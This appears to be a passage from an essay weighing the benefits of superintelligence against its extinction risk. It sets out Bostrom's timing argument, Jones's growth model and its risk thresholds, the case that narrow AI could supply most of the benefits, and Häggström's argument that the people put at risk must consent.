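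This reasoning supports almost any delay but not a permanent halt. Bostrom counts a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone lives on in comfort. Whether a ban on superintelligence would be such a loss depends on what people could achieve without superintelligence. If ordinary research would eventually provide the same medicine and spacecraft, as his technological completion conjecture suggests, the ban would only delay them, which matters little on this view. If only superintelligence could provide them, a permanent ban would lose nearly as much as extinction.

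Even on this view, people cannot wait indefinitely, because other dangers add up in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers against the risk of launching AGI. As Bostrom summarises the result, people should stop waiting when safety improves no faster, in proportion, than other dangers accumulate. Suppose other causes carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and an AI launched now would have a 90% chance of being safe. Waiting another year then helps only if it raises that chance by more than about 0.09 percentage points.

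### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares the risk mainly with the value of becoming richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance δ of ending humanity in each year of use. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Society should keep using the AI until

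v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans spend about $40,000 a year each and value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is now about 6. With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1%, g/δ is 10, and the AI should run until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, so nobody should switch it on.

How long v takes to reach 10 depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure with the number γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People then have to become 55 times richer before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing approaches a limit as people get richer, and v reaches 10 when they are only 57% richer. The AI then runs for 4.5 years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

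In a second version of the model, society takes the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because rich people gain little from more money but lose a lot by dying. Longer life changes the result because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Economic growth alone is a weak reason to take a large risk, and the case for moving quickly depends mostly on medical benefits.

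In this model, giving more weight to the distant future lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does nothing for health, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. These figures assume infinite consumption and γ at 2. The acceptable risk rises in the second case because Jones assumes that a society without AI keeps its present death rate forever, so countless future people would miss out on longer lives. That is a very strong assumption over such long periods.

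Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out spending on safety, which could make a delay worthwhile. Houlden extended the model to include pauses. A 2025 correction to his 2024 post on "The AI Dilemma" fixed code that had missed the best solutions, and showed that some pauses were worthwhile after all. In a 2025 follow-up paper, Jones estimated that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk could be justified even if future generations were given no weight.

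### Could narrow AI supply most of the benefits?

People who want to stop short of superintelligence often reply that narrower systems can provide most of AI's benefits. Anthony Aguirre makes this argument for his proposed training limits, and the lung drug and the breast cancer trial support it, since neither required general AI. If narrow tools could provide 80% of the benefit, delaying superintelligence by a year would need to cut the risk by only about 0.15 percentage points to be worthwhile.

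The reply has an even larger effect in Jones's model. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, AI that halves the death rate justifies a 29% risk of extinction. If narrow medical tools would halve the death rate anyway, superintelligence adds only wealth, and the acceptable risk drops to about 4%. Bostrom accepts a version of this point. He thinks that if people became confident that medicine without superintelligence would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would still be alive then.

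Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach patients. But trials would also delay a superintelligence's treatments, unless it could predict their effects well enough to replace trials.

Narrow AI is a less complete answer to someone who hopes to live for centuries. Nobody knows whether specialised tools could stop ageing, and if only superintelligence can, a permanent ban would still give up most of Bostrom's 1,400 years. This answer also depends on the law allowing narrow tools, and the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill could stop the largest of them.

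### Is anyone owed the growth?

Another reply is that nobody has a right to a richer future, so failing to build AI wrongs no one. This is most convincing for people who may never exist, since someone who is never created cannot complain of missing a long life in space. But anyone who relies on this point must also give up the argument that extinction is especially bad because it prevents trillions of future lives. The case against extinction then rests on the deaths of 8 billion people, which is reason enough for caution, but the harm from years of delay becomes larger by comparison.

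The reply is harder to defend to poor people who are alive now. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and an extinction risk of 2% a year, the average American should refuse to use the AI at all. Someone who consumes half as much should want to use it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion about old, sick or poor people, who have less to lose and less time to wait. But rich countries could help many of them now with money, vaccines and clean water, without risking extinction.

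### Those who bear the risk did not choose it

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström points out that the driver at least asks his passengers, while AI companies have asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

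Häggström wants democratic consent, through elections in which voters understand the risk and the campaigns centre on it. He does not think everyone should have a veto, as a patient does over an operation, because one refusal could then stop any large project. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. He also accuses Bostrom of ignoring consent, future generations and what people actually want. He suspects most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

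In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom told critics that he was examining only one part of ethics and would not endorse it as the whole. That answers the complaint about future generations but not the one about consent, because his model does cover people now alive.

Younger and older people also have conflicting interests in when AI is launched. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, while an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance. If AI would end all deaths, a year's delay would benefit the 20-year-old if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.07 percentage points, but it would benefit the 80-year-old only if it cut that risk by more than about 5 points. No single launch date is best for both, and averaging their interests would obscure this conflict.

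Setting a limit on acceptable risk does not settle the question either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of AI. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because a 2% risk per release brings the total chance of extinction to just over 50% after 35 releases. Binder adds that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to take larger gambles than would be best for humanity.

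Consent also matters when a government decides not to build. The children who went blind while officials argued about Golden Rice had no say, and neither would a patient who died during a pause in AI research. But builders have a heavier duty to obtain consent than those who ask for a limited delay, because voters can end a pause that does too much harm, while nobody could reverse an extinction. The difference is much smaller for a ban designed so that later voters cannot lift it.
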